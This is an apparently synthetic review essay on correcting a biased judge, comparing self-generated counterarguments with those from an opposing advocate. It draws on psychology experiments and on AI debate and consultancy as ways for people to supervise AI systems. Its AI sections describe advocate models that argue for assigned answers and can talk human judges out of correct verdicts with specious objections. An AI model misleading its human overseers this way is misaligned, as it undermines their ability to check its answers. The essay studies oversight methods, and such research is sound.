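# Self-generated and opponent-supplied counterarguments as ways to correct a judge

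## Two ways to correct a judge, and how correction is measured

Research on persuasion, trials and the supervision of AI systems often involves a judge, a person or AI model who reads arguments and decides which of two answers is right. Judges seldom start neutral, and people tend to rate evidence as stronger when it fits what they already believe, which psychologists call biased assimilation. A judge who leans towards the wrong answer can be corrected in two ways: by thinking up objections to their own view, or by hearing objections from someone arguing for the other answer. Both are forms of debiasing, which means any procedure meant to reduce a systematic error in judgment rather than to move opinion in a chosen direction.

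In one dispute from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges compared two statements about American aviation policy in the 1970s. In the first, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. In the second, it paid for exploratory research into such flights and moved on after concluding that they were not viable. The first statement is true, but a judge who believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably prefer the second, which sounds reasonable. Suppose this judge then either lists reasons why the second statement might be wrong or reads the argument of the first statement's advocate, who points out that Concorde, a British-French supersonic jet, began carrying passengers in 1976.

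The instruction to list reasons against one's current view is called consider-the-opposite, after *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), which proposed that several biases come from failing to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. The objections the judge then thinks of are self-generated counterarguments. The Concorde point is an opponent-supplied counterargument because it comes from an advocate with a known interest in the other answer.

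### Content and authorship

The two ways to correct a judge differ in which arguments reach the judge (content) and who thought of them (authorship). Experiments often vary both at once, which makes their results hard to interpret.

Content matters because a judge working alone has only what they know and happen to recall. A judge who has never heard of Concorde will not think of it, however hard they try. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives an example in which two AI agents argue about whether a person should go on vacation to Alaska or Bali. Bali sounds better until the agent proposing Alaska objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time, which the person had not remembered. Bali's advocate replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and the person had not known such a service existed. A prompt to consider the opposite might have reminded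 them of the passport, but not of the expedited service.

Who people think wrote an argument affects how they judge it, even when the words stay the same. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) asked people to solve five short logic problems and write down a reason for each answer. The participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and a reason from "another participant", and could change their minds. On one problem, the experimenters presented the participant's own answer and reason as the other person's, and a different answer as the participant's. Among participants who did not notice the switch, 56% rejected their own argument in the first experiment and 58% in the second. They rejected their arguments for invalid answers more often than those for valid ones (66% versus 41% in the first experiment).

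In the first experiment, 53% of participants reported noticing the switch, and those who had answered correctly noticed more often, so the people who remained were not a random sample. The switch also changed more than authorship. The argument now contradicted the answer participants thought they had given, and people examine arguments more closely when they disagree with the conclusion. The experiment therefore supports a joint effect of authorship and disagreement, which is still the relevant effect here because a judge who hears an opponent encounters both.

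The stranger in that experiment had nothing to gain from being believed. The same is true of the experimenters, lecturers and other participants who supply the arguments in many studies. Neutrally supplied counterarguments are therefore a third case, distinct from both self-generated and opponent-supplied ones. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, compared people who wrote their own explanations for an alternative claim with people who read counter-speech that the researchers had prepared. Miller and Wozniak (2001), in *Counter-Attitudinal Advocacy*, had 60 psychology students write essays. Some argued against their own attitude with the arguments they thought most effective, while others outlined the arguments from a lecture series. Attitudes moved more among students who used their own arguments. Neither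 study included an adversary, so neither shows how self-generated arguments would compare with an advocate's.

An advocate's visible stake gives the judge a reason to discount what the advocate says. Source derogation means dismissing an argument by attacking the honesty, competence or motives of whoever makes it. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) describes it as a low-effort alternative to counterarguing, because the judge has to process only one cue, the source. Reactance is resistance that arises when the recipient feels a message as pressure on their freedom to decide. It can move the recipient's opinion away from the message even when the message is in their interest.

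Self-persuasion, a change of belief caused by producing arguments oneself, should avoid both obstacles. *Quick question or intensive inquiry* (Loman, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons to expect it to work better than supplied arguments: people correct less for information that comes from their own heads, reactance does not arise, and people choose the reasons they find most compelling. The evidence for this advantage is limited. Loman and colleagues caution that most studies of self-persuasion in media messages had low statistical power. In their own experiment, in which 149 people tasted beer, neither a poster asking why one should drink less nor a poster telling people to do so changed how much they drank. People also judge a case to be stronger when arguments for it come to mind easily, so asking for a few arguments can persuade more than asking for many.

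Loman and colleagues' first reason is awkward for anyone who wants judges to be right, and not merely persuaded. If people check their own arguments less, they will accept their own bad objections along with the good ones.

### The four conditions

A judge may have no counterarguments, only their own, only an opponent's, or both. Most questions about the two routes come down to comparing two of these conditions. Comparing "own only" or "opponent only" with "neither" shows whether that route corrects anything. Comparing "own only" with "opponent only" tests the routes against each other, but content and authorship will both vary unless the experimenter matches the content. For a judge who will hear an advocate anyway, the practical comparison is between "both" and "opponent only", which measures what thinking up objections adds.

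Combining two helpful steps can work less well than using one alone. Lemmen, Keizer and colleagues (2020), in *Convince Yourself to Do the Right Thing*, tested this at a Dutch zoo whose rules forbid visitors to lure the free-roaming monkeys. The zoo, a credible source on monkeys, took the place of the opponent, and its arguments favoured the rule. Visitors passed signs giving three arguments for the rule, a sign asking why they should not lure the monkeys, both, or neither. Observers saw 17% of visitors break the rule with no signs, 7% with the arguments, 7% with the question and 11% with both. The combination did worse than the question alone, and the gap between the combination and the arguments alone fell just short of significance (p = 0.052).

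Lemmen and colleagues had foreseen this possibility. Visitors who have just read the arguments may no longer feel that their answer is their own, or may feel that someone is testing them. The experiment's setting is quite different from that of a judge in a dispute. The observers also watched each condition on different mornings, and although these were chosen for similar weather and crowds, some of the difference may be due to the mornings. Still, the result is reason enough to measure the value of "both" rather than assume it.

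### AI debate and consultancy

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues worry, among other things, about the judge described above, who already believes one agent's false opening statement. They leave it to experiment whether any reply would change that judge's mind.

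In their version, the agents choose what to argue and may agree. Experimenters more often assign the two agents opposing answers, which is what "two-sided AI debate" means here.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. A single expert argues for one answer, and the judge may ask questions. The experimenters pick the answer at random, so that the answer is right half the time. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that each round allowed as much argument as a round of debate. They meant consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human feedback, in which a person rates the output of a single system and nobody rebuts it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) extends the comparison to everyday use, where a person deciding whether to accept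 one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge. In a variant called open consultancy, the AI system picks the answer it will defend.

Debate fits easily into the four conditions because one debater is always arguing against the judge's lean. Consultancy fits badly. If the consultant backs the answer the judge already favours, the judge hears only the objections that their own questions bring out. If the consultant backs the other answer, the judge hears objections that nobody answers. An average over many consultancies mixes these two situations.

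### Attitude change, bias and accuracy

Studies of the two routes report three outcomes that are easily confused. Attitude change is how far opinion moves in the direction the persuader wants, and measuring it requires no right answer. Miller and Wozniak measured it, as did Lemmen and colleagues when they asked visitors how important the rule was. Reduction of bias is how far a systematic distortion shrinks, measured against some standard. Siebert and Siebert used the opinion each participant had held before reading a piece of misinformation, and checked how close participants came to it after the researchers had retracted the misinformation and applied a remedy. That opinion need not be correct. Gain in accuracy is the rise in the share of judges who choose the right answer, so researchers can measure it only on questions whose answer they know.

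Bias can fall while accuracy stays the same. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that considering the opposite works either because people split the difference between two possibilities or because they become less certain and move toward the middle. Suppose one judge gives the right answer a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%. After considering the opposite, they move to 60% and 40%. The gap between them has shrunk from 80 points to 20, but the first judge is still right and the second still wrong. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the scoring. The number of correct verdicts hasn't changed. Michael and colleagues, however, score a judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gives to the right answer, minus a small penalty for long sessions. On the logarithm alone, the two judges' average improves from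 −1.74 to −1.03, because the logarithm heavily penalizes confident errors.

Judges' opinions can also change a great deal without becoming more accurate. In the consultancies that Carro and colleagues ran with human judges, 34 of 80 judges changed their answer, 16 from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, so the number of correct judges fell from 41 to 39. But their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, so a researcher who recorded only changes of opinion and confidence would have thought the consultants very effective. In the matching debates fewer judges switched, 23 of 92, but 19 of them switched to the right answer, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

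Consultancy corrected 16 of the 39 judges who started out wrong (41%), and debate corrected 19 of 54 (35%). Among judges who started out right, consultancy misled 18 of 41 (44%) and debate misled 4 of 38 (11%). The groups are small, but on these counts debate did better only because it misled a smaller share of the judges who started out right.

If *a* is the share of judges who begin with the right answer, *c* the share of wrong judges whom a procedure corrects, and *m* the share of right judges whom it misleads, then the procedure changes accuracy by (1 − *a*)*c* − *am*. A procedure that corrects 30% of the wrong judges and misleads 10% of the right ones raises accuracy by ten percentage points when half the judges begin right, but leaves it unchanged when three quarters do. An experiment that tests only people who begin with the wrong answer can measure *c* but not *m*.

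*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) bears on judges who know that the AI system they are using is usually correct. In the study, 192 people answered difficult questions with the help of a model that got 75% of them right. Half read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. Those arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, but the study found no overall advantage across all the questions.

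## What theory predicts for each source of counterarguments

In comparing self-generated and opponent-supplied counterarguments, economists and philosophers have mostly written about how objections are supplied, while psychologists have mostly written about what people do with them.

### Why an opponent should find more

Courts and governments often rely on advocates, who each look for evidence on one side, although one impartial investigator could look on both. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains this by the incentive to search. In the model, as restated in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), a decision maker chooses policy A, policy B or the status quo. There may be good reasons for A, B, both or neither, and finding out takes effort. The decision maker cannot prove to an outsider how hard anyone searched or what they found, so pay can depend only on the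 final decision. If both reasons turn up, they cancel out and the status quo stays, just as it would if nobody had found anything. An investigator who looks on both sides therefore earns no more for finding two reasons than for finding none.

For example, suppose each search costs 1 and finds a reason 40% of the time. An investigator who searches only for A gets the policy changed 40% of the time. Searching for B as well raises this to 48%, the chance of finding exactly one reason. Because the second search adds only eight points, the investigator needs a bonus of 12.5 for each change of policy to make it worthwhile, and so earns 6 on average for work that costs 2. Two advocates, who each get a bonus only if their own policy wins, are much cheaper. When both search, each wins 24% of the time, so a bonus of about 4.2 just covers each advocate's cost. If searches succeed at least half the time,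 no bonus will persuade the single investigator to make the second search.

The parallel with a judge in a dispute is loose, because the judge earns no bonus for reaching a verdict. But a judge who is fairly satisfied with one answer has a similar reason to stop searching, since more searching can only reopen a question that looks closed. The opponent has the most to gain from searching at that point.

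An opponent can have an advantage without knowing more than the judge. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who investigates with one who listens to two interested parties. Listening is strictly better, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. In Shin's model, each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, which is not true of the arbitrator's own information.

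Competition also makes it harder to hide information. According to Beniers and colleagues' summary, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) considered parties who already hold the relevant information and can conceal it but not falsify it. A sophisticated judge understands the parties' motives and draws conclusions from what they leave out. An unsophisticated judge learns only what the parties disclose, and benefits when their interests conflict, because one party often wants to disclose what the other would like to hide.

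These results from Milgrom and Roberts's model and from Dewatripont and Tirole's assume that nobody can invent evidence, so a judge never hears a specious objection. In *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, Emons and Fluet found that competing parties who must pay to present evidence typically do not reveal all of it, and that the decision maker can sometimes do better by barring one of them from reporting. In *Efficient communication in organizations*, Vaccari found that the best arrangement is still adversarial, with the parties speaking in sequence, when they can misreport at a cost. The case for competing advocates therefore holds despite some dishonesty, as long as lying is costly to the liar.

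In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued for real opponents on other grounds. He wrote that it is not enough to learn the opposing arguments from one's own teachers, who supply the refutations along with them. A person "must be able to hear them from persons who actually believe them", since only they will defend them in earnest and do their utmost for them. Barristers and AI debaters who argue for an assigned answer may meet Mill's demand for effort, but not his demand for belief. As a fallback, where an important truth has no opponents, Mill recommended imagining some and supplying them with the strongest arguments a skilful devil's advocate could devise, which is roughly the consider-the-opposite method.

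### The argumentative theory of reasoning

The psychologist Hugo Mercier and the philosopher Dan Sperber think people are poor at arguing against themselves, so self-generated counterarguments should correct a judge less well than an opponent's. According to the argumentative theory they set out in 2011, the main function of reasoning is to exchange arguments with other people. Somebody who wants to convince others gains little by finding arguments for the other side, so people mostly produce arguments for their own. They also don't try very hard, since it takes less effort to offer a mediocre argument and improve it once someone objects. Listeners, however, want to avoid falling for bad arguments but would lose out if they ignored good ones. The theory therefore predicts that people are biased and lazy when they produce arguments, but demanding and objective when they evaluate other people's.

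Mercier (2016), in *The Argumentative Theory*, illustrates lazy reasoning with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents and then find reasons to support that answer, although the correct answer is 5 cents. In a group, a single member who has the right answer nearly always convinces the rest. On problems of this kind, people who are very confident in the wrong answer are as likely as less confident people to change their minds when they see an argument for the correct one.

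Mercier also argues that people reasoning alone with a settled opinion accumulate support for it, while those with conflicting intuitions find arguments for each and adopt the one with the most available arguments. Consider-the-opposite can be seen as an attempt to move a judge from a settled opinion to conflicting intuitions. On Mercier's account, this helps only if arguments for the right answer come to mind.

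The theory predicts less benefit from an opponent whom the judge cannot question. Mercier suggests that people who read an argument against their view often judge its strength fairly but then think of counterarguments that nobody is there to answer, so they can end up more convinced of their original position. A judge who reads a finished debate transcript is in this situation unless a debater happened to anticipate the judge's counterarguments. Mercier also holds that discussion works only if the participants share some incentive, even if it is just a wish to have accurate beliefs. Two advocates in a debate that one must lose share no such incentive. The success of discussion groups is therefore weaker evidence for adversarial debate than it first appears.

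### How well selective laziness has held up

In experiments that tested both halves of the theory, Trouche and colleagues showed people their own arguments as if someone else had written them. The second experiment added a stage to measure how critical people are while producing an argument. Participants gave a quick, intuitive answer to each logic problem, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer. Only 23 participants changed their answer while 141 kept it, and those who were wrong at first were not significantly more likely to change than those who were right (17% against 13%). When the same arguments were presented as another person's, participants who did not notice that the arguments were their own rejected 69% of those for invalid answers and 43% of those for valid ones.

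This is good evidence that justifying an answer does little to correct it, but weaker evidence about consider-the-opposite, because nobody asked the participants for reasons against their answers. Someone who defends a view lazily might still find good arguments against it if asked.

The improvement in accuracy is also weaker evidence of careful evaluation than it looks. In the first experiment, the share of valid answers among people who missed the switch rose from 41% to 62%. But the experimenters had told everyone who gave an invalid answer that they had given the valid one, and everyone who gave the valid answer that they had given an invalid one. Participants who ignored the arguments and kept whatever answer they believed was theirs would have scored about 59%. The gap between the rejection rates for invalid and valid arguments is better evidence. However, rejecting an invalid argument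 meant keeping a valid answer, so some participants may have recognized the right answer without finding the flaw in the argument.

There seems to be no independent replication. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which the same group used the switching trick again. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw an estimate from "another participant" and could revise their own. On ordinary questions, where the other estimate was the correct figure, people moved only 16% to 23% of the way towards it. On the manipulated questions, the experimenters presented the participant's real estimate as the other participant's and a different number as the participant's own. People then moved 22% to 39% of the way towards their real estimate, so they stayed closer to a number they had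 never given for that country.

Fewer participants noticed the switch this time, between 16% and 32%, which reduces the worry that only inattentive people remained in the sample. The results confirm that people treat an opinion differently when they believe it is theirs. But the estimates came without arguments, so the results do not show that people get better at separating good arguments from bad ones. If anything, the results are evidence against using an opponent, whose objections also come from someone else.

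### Why a judge might listen better to themselves

Cognitive-response theory gives a reason to prefer the judge's own objections. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald proposed in 1968 that a persuasive message works through the thoughts it provokes in the recipient, and much less through how well the recipient learns its content. Readers move towards the message if they respond with supporting thoughts, and stay put or move away if they respond with rebuttals. An opponent will therefore have trouble persuading a judge who leans the wrong way, because many of the judge's thoughts about the opponent's objections will be rebuttals. Asking the judge for objections produces the useful thoughts directly, although a judge who struggles to think of any may conclude that there is little to be said against their view. Judges also won't dismiss their own objections because they distrust the source, as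 they might with an opponent's.

Greenwald and Mercier both think that a good argument can fail because of the counterarguments it provokes. They differ on the step before that, when people evaluate the argument itself. Mercier believes this evaluation is fairly objective, but lists as an open question whether trust in the source or prior belief in the conclusion biases it.

Some discount for an opponent is reasonable. Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, defend a Bayesian approach to argument in which the reliability of the source affects how strong an argument is. Suppose a neutral person would raise a certain objection 80% of the time if it were sound and 20% of the time if it were not. Hearing it then multiplies the odds that it is sound by four. An opponent who wants to win might raise it 95% of the time if sound and 60% of the time if unsound, and hearing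 it from them multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. In logarithms, the scale on which such factors add up, the opponent's objection carries a third of the weight of the neutral person's. (The percentages are invented.)

The discount should disappear when the judge can check the argument. Mercier and Sperber (2019) point out that a mathematical proof from a scoundrel should convince a competent audience as well as the same proof from an honest person. They expect the speaker's standing to affect how much effort people put into understanding the reasons, but not the verdict they reach after a given amount of effort. *Objective Evaluation of Demonstrative Arguments* (Trouche, Shao and Mercier, 2019) reports four experiments in which distrust of the source sometimes made a difference. Reaction times and performance on further problems suggested that distrust changed how many times people considered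 an argument, without directly changing how they evaluated it.

Most disputes involve facts as well as proofs, which makes it harder for an opponent's objections to be both new to the judge and checkable. An opponent is most useful when they know something the judge does not, such as the year Concorde entered service, but the judge has to take that claim on trust unless they can look it up. If the judge can verify an objection just by thinking, they also had some chance of finding it alone.

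### A worked model

The arguments above depend on the share of available objections that the judge finds alone and the weight the judge gives to an opponent's objections. A small model with invented numbers shows how these two quantities trade off.

Suppose a judge gives the wrong answer a probability of 70%. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability for an answer divided by the probability against it, are easier to work with because independent pieces of evidence add. A probability of 70% is a log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and 50% is a log-odds of zero. Suppose also that all the sound objections to the wrong answer would lower its log-odds by 1.5 if the judge fully believed them. If the judge on its own finds a share *s* of them and believes them fully, the log-odds fall to 0.85 − 1.5*s*. If an opponent presents all of them and the judge gives them a weight *w*, the log-odds fall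 to 0.85 − 1.5*w*.

| Objections the judge takes into account | Fall in log-odds | Log-odds afterwards | Confidence in the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
| Own only, 40% found | 0.60 | 0.25 | 56% |
| Opponent's only, 70% weight | 1.05 | −0.20 | 45% |
| Opponent's, then consider-the-opposite, 80% weight | 1.20 | −0.35 | 41% |

The opponent does better whenever *w* is greater than *s*, regardless of the judge's starting confidence or the strength of the objections. With these numbers, only the opponent changes the verdict, because the judge has to absorb about 56% of the objections' force to cross the halfway point.

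There is little evidence on either quantity. For *s*, *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy* cites research in which many people, when asked for counterarguments, elaborated on their own preferred explanation instead, which suggests that *s* is low. For *w*, the life-expectancy experiments would suggest about 0.2 if their results carried over. At that weight the opponent would bring the judge down only to 63%, and the judge would do better alone. But those participants saw only numbers, without reasons, and the group that ran the experiments expects strong arguments to overcome this resistance.

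A consider-the-opposite step after the debate cannot add many objections, because the opponent has already presented them, but it might raise the weight the judge gives them. Mercier notes that people sometimes reason in a more balanced way after meeting counterarguments in a discussion. If the judge came to treat the 40% of objections they could have found alone as their own, and gave those full weight and the rest 70%, the average weight would be 82%, close to the table's last row. Confidence would fall by about four points more than after the debate alone, and the verdict would stay the same. The step would change the verdict only for a judge near the threshold, such as one whose weight on the objections rose from 50% to 60%.

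A judge might also count the same objection twice, once when hearing it and once when thinking of it. Adding 0.60 to 1.05 gives 1.65, which is more than all the objections are worth, and confidence falls to 31%. In this example the error moves the judge toward the truth, but only because the objections were sound.

### When the judge was right

Suppose instead that the judge's 70% lean was towards the right answer, and that the opponent's objections seem to be worth 1.5 but are worth nothing. The opponent still takes the judge from 70% to 45%, so the judge now chooses the wrong answer. A consider-the-opposite step that raises the weight the judge gives the objections to 80% lowers confidence in the right answer by another four points. A judge who worked alone and thought of 40% of the specious objections would end at 56% and still choose the right answer.

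When a judge is usually right, an opponent has more chances to talk the judge out of a correct answer than to correct a wrong one. A well-calibrated judge who is 70% confident in each of ten answers will be right about seven of them on average. If an opponent disputed all ten and always persuaded the judge, whether the objections were sound or specious, it would correct three errors and create seven new ones. The judge would then be right three times out of ten, compared with seven when working alone.

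The opponent is therefore worth having only if something, perhaps the judge's own evaluation, makes sound objections count for more than specious ones. In the model, sound objections need a weight above 56% and specious ones a weight below it. The rejection rates in Trouche and colleagues' first experiment imply that people accepted 59% of their own valid arguments and 34% of their own invalid ones. With these figures as weights, the judge would end up 49% confident in the wrong answer in the first case and 58% confident in the right answer in the second, narrowly correct both times. But the figures are shares of people, not weights, and the stranger had no stake in the outcome, so they show little more than how large a gap between the two weights the judge would need.

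The other advocate can also change the outcome by answering the objections. With an opponent's weight of 70%, the advocate for the right answer has to remove just over 19% of the specious objections' apparent force to keep the judge on the right side. If a consider-the-opposite step has raised the weight to 80%, the advocate has to remove 29%. When the judge leans toward the wrong answer, the advocate for that answer has to remove the same shares of the sound objections' force to keep the judge in error. The step therefore makes both good and bad corrections harder to prevent. Whether it helps depends on how much more easily people can rebut a specious objection than a sound one.

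## Experiments in which judges write their own counterarguments

In the worked model, how well a judge did alone depended on the share of sound objections they could find. Experiments on self-generated counterarguments rarely measure that share. Most compare people who received some version of the consider-the-opposite instruction with people who did not, and measure how much their judgments differ. Only a few used questions with a known answer, so most of the evidence is about changes in opinion or bias rather than accuracy.

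### Weighing evidence about the death penalty

In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 48 Stanford undergraduates, some for and some against capital punishment, short summaries of two studies. One study concluded that executions deter crime and the other found no deterrent effect. Each side thought the study that supported its view was better and ended up more committed to its position.

Lord and colleagues repeated the task five years later with three groups of 20 supporters and 20 opponents. People who read the summaries without special instructions moved further apart, as before. Those told to be as objective and unbiased as possible polarized just as much. The third group had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study as highly, or as poorly, if it had found the opposite, and they polarized significantly less than the other two groups.

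This instruction asks readers to check that they hold evidence on both sides to the same standard, not to produce counterarguments. Someone who has excused a weak method because they liked the result can notice this without learning anything more about capital punishment. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a prompt can reduce a double standard, but weak evidence that people can think of objections they had missed.

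The second experiment tested the same idea on impressions of personality. People who are testing a belief about someone, such as that a stranger is outgoing, tend to look for evidence that confirms it. Across the two experiments, Lord and colleagues prompted people to consider the opposite both with explicit instructions and with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, this corrected the bias more than telling people to be fair did. This also makes it less likely that participants were just giving the experimenters what they wanted, because telling people to be unbiased makes the desired behavior more obvious and so should have worked better if they were.

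Later tests of whether consider-the-opposite reduces biased assimilation have been less encouraging. Daniel Laughlin's 2001 dissertation found a significant effect on views about technology in education but not on views about capital punishment. A stricter test in 2023 was a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed the plan and agreed to publish before the researchers had results. It compared consider-the-opposite with teaching people about bias and with a message about social norms. The control group showed both biased assimilation and selective exposure, a preference for reading material one agrees with. None of the three techniques significantly reduced biased assimilation relative to the control group. The social-norms message reduced selective exposure, but there was little evidence that consider-the-opposite did.

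The control group was clearly biased, so a lack of bias to correct cannot explain the null result. A non-significant result does not prove that the effect is zero, but I would not rely on the 1984 finding alone to predict that the instruction will make a judge weigh two sides' evidence more evenly.

### Prices, suspects and predictions

When people consider a number, even an arbitrary one, their later estimates tend to drift towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the best-known demonstration, people considered whether African countries made up more or less than a given percentage of the United Nations, then estimated the actual percentage. Those given 65% estimated 45% on average, while those given 10% estimated 25%. Neither prizes for accuracy nor warnings about the effect eliminated it.

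Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested the consider-the-opposite strategy on 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years' experience. An experimenter brought in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett and asked whether a dent was worth repairing, given the car's value. He mentioned his own guess at that value, either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks. He told half the experts that a friend thought the figure was too low or too high, and asked them for arguments against his figure. All the experts then estimated the car's value.

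| Experimenter's guess | Average estimate, no counterarguments | Average estimate after counterarguments |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap between the two | 1,043 | 347 |

Counterarguments reduced the gap by two thirds (p < 0.04 for the difference). The reported test statistics imply a standard deviation within groups of about 650 marks, so the gap fell from about 1.6 to 0.5 standard deviations. These figures are rough because each cell had only 15 experts.

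It is less clear that the estimates became more accurate. An independent expert had said that a dealer would pay about 3,300 marks for the car and sell it for about 4,500. Measured against 3,300, both groups' average estimates improved. Measured against 4,500, the average estimate of the experts who had heard the high guess went from 937 marks too low to 1,370 marks too low, which outweighed the improvement in the other group. The bias shrank by either standard because it was measured only as the gap between the two groups' estimates.

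The experts learned from the remark about the friend that somebody disagreed and in which direction, so some of the shift may have come from the friend's opinion and not from the arguments the experts found. Experts who listed more arguments against the high guess gave lower estimates (r = −0.39), but the correlation fell short of conventional significance, and experts who already thought the car was worth little may have had more arguments to list.

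In a second experiment, 31 students estimated how likely it was that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and that Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated to run in it. They first compared each probability with 20% or 80%, figures they believed to be random. Listing three arguments in favor raised the estimates by about half a standard deviation, and listing three against lowered them by about as much. The gap between people who saw 20% and those who saw 80% did not shrink significantly. Mussweiler and colleagues note that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgment if the judge is correcting for an influence that does not exist.

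People can also bias themselves by committing to a view early. In Barbara O'Brien's *Prime Suspect* (2009), students read the first half of a police file that pointed weakly to a man, Bill Briggs. Some then named the most likely culprit and explained their choice. After reading the rest of the file, which had evidence for and against Briggs, they remembered the facts as more consistent with his guilt than other students did and suggested more lines of investigation aimed at him. In a second study, students who also explained why their suspect might be innocent were about as biased as those who had never named one, so the counterarguments seem to have removed only the bias that came from committing early. A later police-investigation experiment, *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, found that telling people to look for falsifying evidence changed the investigative steps they proposed,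 though the researchers caution that the initial bias may not have taken hold.

The harm O'Brien found resembles the explanation bias, in which explaining how something could happen makes it seem more likely. In a 1977 experiment by Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz, people read psychiatric case histories and explained why a patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide. They then thought the event more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical. Asking people to explain the opposite outcome as well reduces the bias, and Hirt and Markman investigated why in *Multiple Explanation* (1995).

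Hirt and Markman proposed that a second explanation makes people realize that the outcome is hard to predict, so they imagine further possibilities and favor whichever comes most easily to mind. They doubted that people merely split the difference between the explained outcomes, or feel less certain and move to the middle of the scale. An event with only two outcomes cannot separate these accounts, so they used events with more. Suppose someone explains why a special-education pupil who joins an ordinary class might improve, and then why the pupil's results might stay the same. If people split the difference, the person should forecast slight improvement. If people become less certain, the person should choose the middle of the scale, with low confidence. If Hirt and Markman are right, the forecast could fall anywhere, including on a decline that the person was never asked to explain.

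In Hirt and Markman's first two studies, explaining a second outcome reduced the bias, whether or not it was the opposite of the first. The results also indicated that people had considered further alternatives without being prompted. A third study found that the plausibility of the alternative mattered. A judge choosing between two answers has no third answer to consider, but there may be several ways for the favored answer to be wrong. Hirt and Markman's results suggest that finding one plausible way is enough to start the judge looking for others.

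Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2017), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, tested the method with a questionnaire sent to Swedish municipal courts. Replies came from 239 professional judges and 372 lay judges, who sit on trials without legal training. The questionnaire described an assault trial in which one witness had recently served two years in prison for weapons offenses. The judges rated how much this conviction damaged his credibility, from "not at all" to "strongly". Some first had to write down reasons why it would and would not do so.

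The exercise changed little. Among professional judges, 76% of those who wrote no reasons and 79% of those who did said that the conviction made no difference. Seven of the 143 who wrote no reasons thought it clearly or strongly damaging, compared with none of the 96 who did. Among lay judges, the shares who said it made no difference were 63% and 61%. Zenker and colleagues put the probability that writing reasons reduced the weight given to the conviction at 87% for professional judges and 38% for lay judges. The overall effect explained about 0.1% of the variance (partial eta squared = 0.001, p = 0.51), and they call the result inconclusive. Detecting an effect that small with 95% power would take about 13,000 people. (The paper gives a figure of nearly 13 million, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.)

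There was little bias to remove, since most judges already disregarded the conviction. The groups may also have differed, because fewer professional judges returned the longer questionnaire and the researchers excluded anyone who was asked for reasons but gave none. The researchers did not decide in advance how much weight the conviction deserved. They assumed that giving it less weight was an improvement, which is reasonable, but they did not measure accuracy.

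### Questions with a known answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) put people in a position closer to that of a judge in a dispute. Participants answered two-option general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability that their choice was right. Most people are poorly calibrated, usually because they are overconfident. In earlier studies, people were right on about 75% of the answers they had given a 90% chance, and wrong on about 20% of the answers they felt certain of.

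In the first experiment, 73 volunteers answered ten questions in the ordinary way. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each option and rated the strength of each reason. Their calibration improved markedly, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they considered at least 90% likely to be right.

The second experiment tested which reasons improved calibration. Two hundred people chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason for the answer had no effect, probably because people do this anyway. Writing a reason against it significantly improved calibration. Writing one of each produced a slight improvement that was not significant. In that condition, the reason against was often just a qualification of the reason for. This may also help explain why Zenker and colleagues'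 exercise, which asked for reasons on both sides, had so little effect.

Koriat and colleagues report a calibration score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the share of correct answers. It was between 0.014 and 0.017 for ordinary questions and between 0.010 and 0.012 for questions with reasons. The square roots of these scores put the typical gap between confidence and success at about 12 or 13 percentage points for ordinary questions and 10 or 11 for questions with reasons. The scores pool all three kinds of reason, so the improvement from writing a reason against was presumably larger.

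The share of correct answers also rose, but only slightly in the second experiment. Most of the gain was in how sure people were, not in which answer they chose. This would improve a judge's score under the logarithmic rule that Michael and colleagues use, but would change few verdicts.

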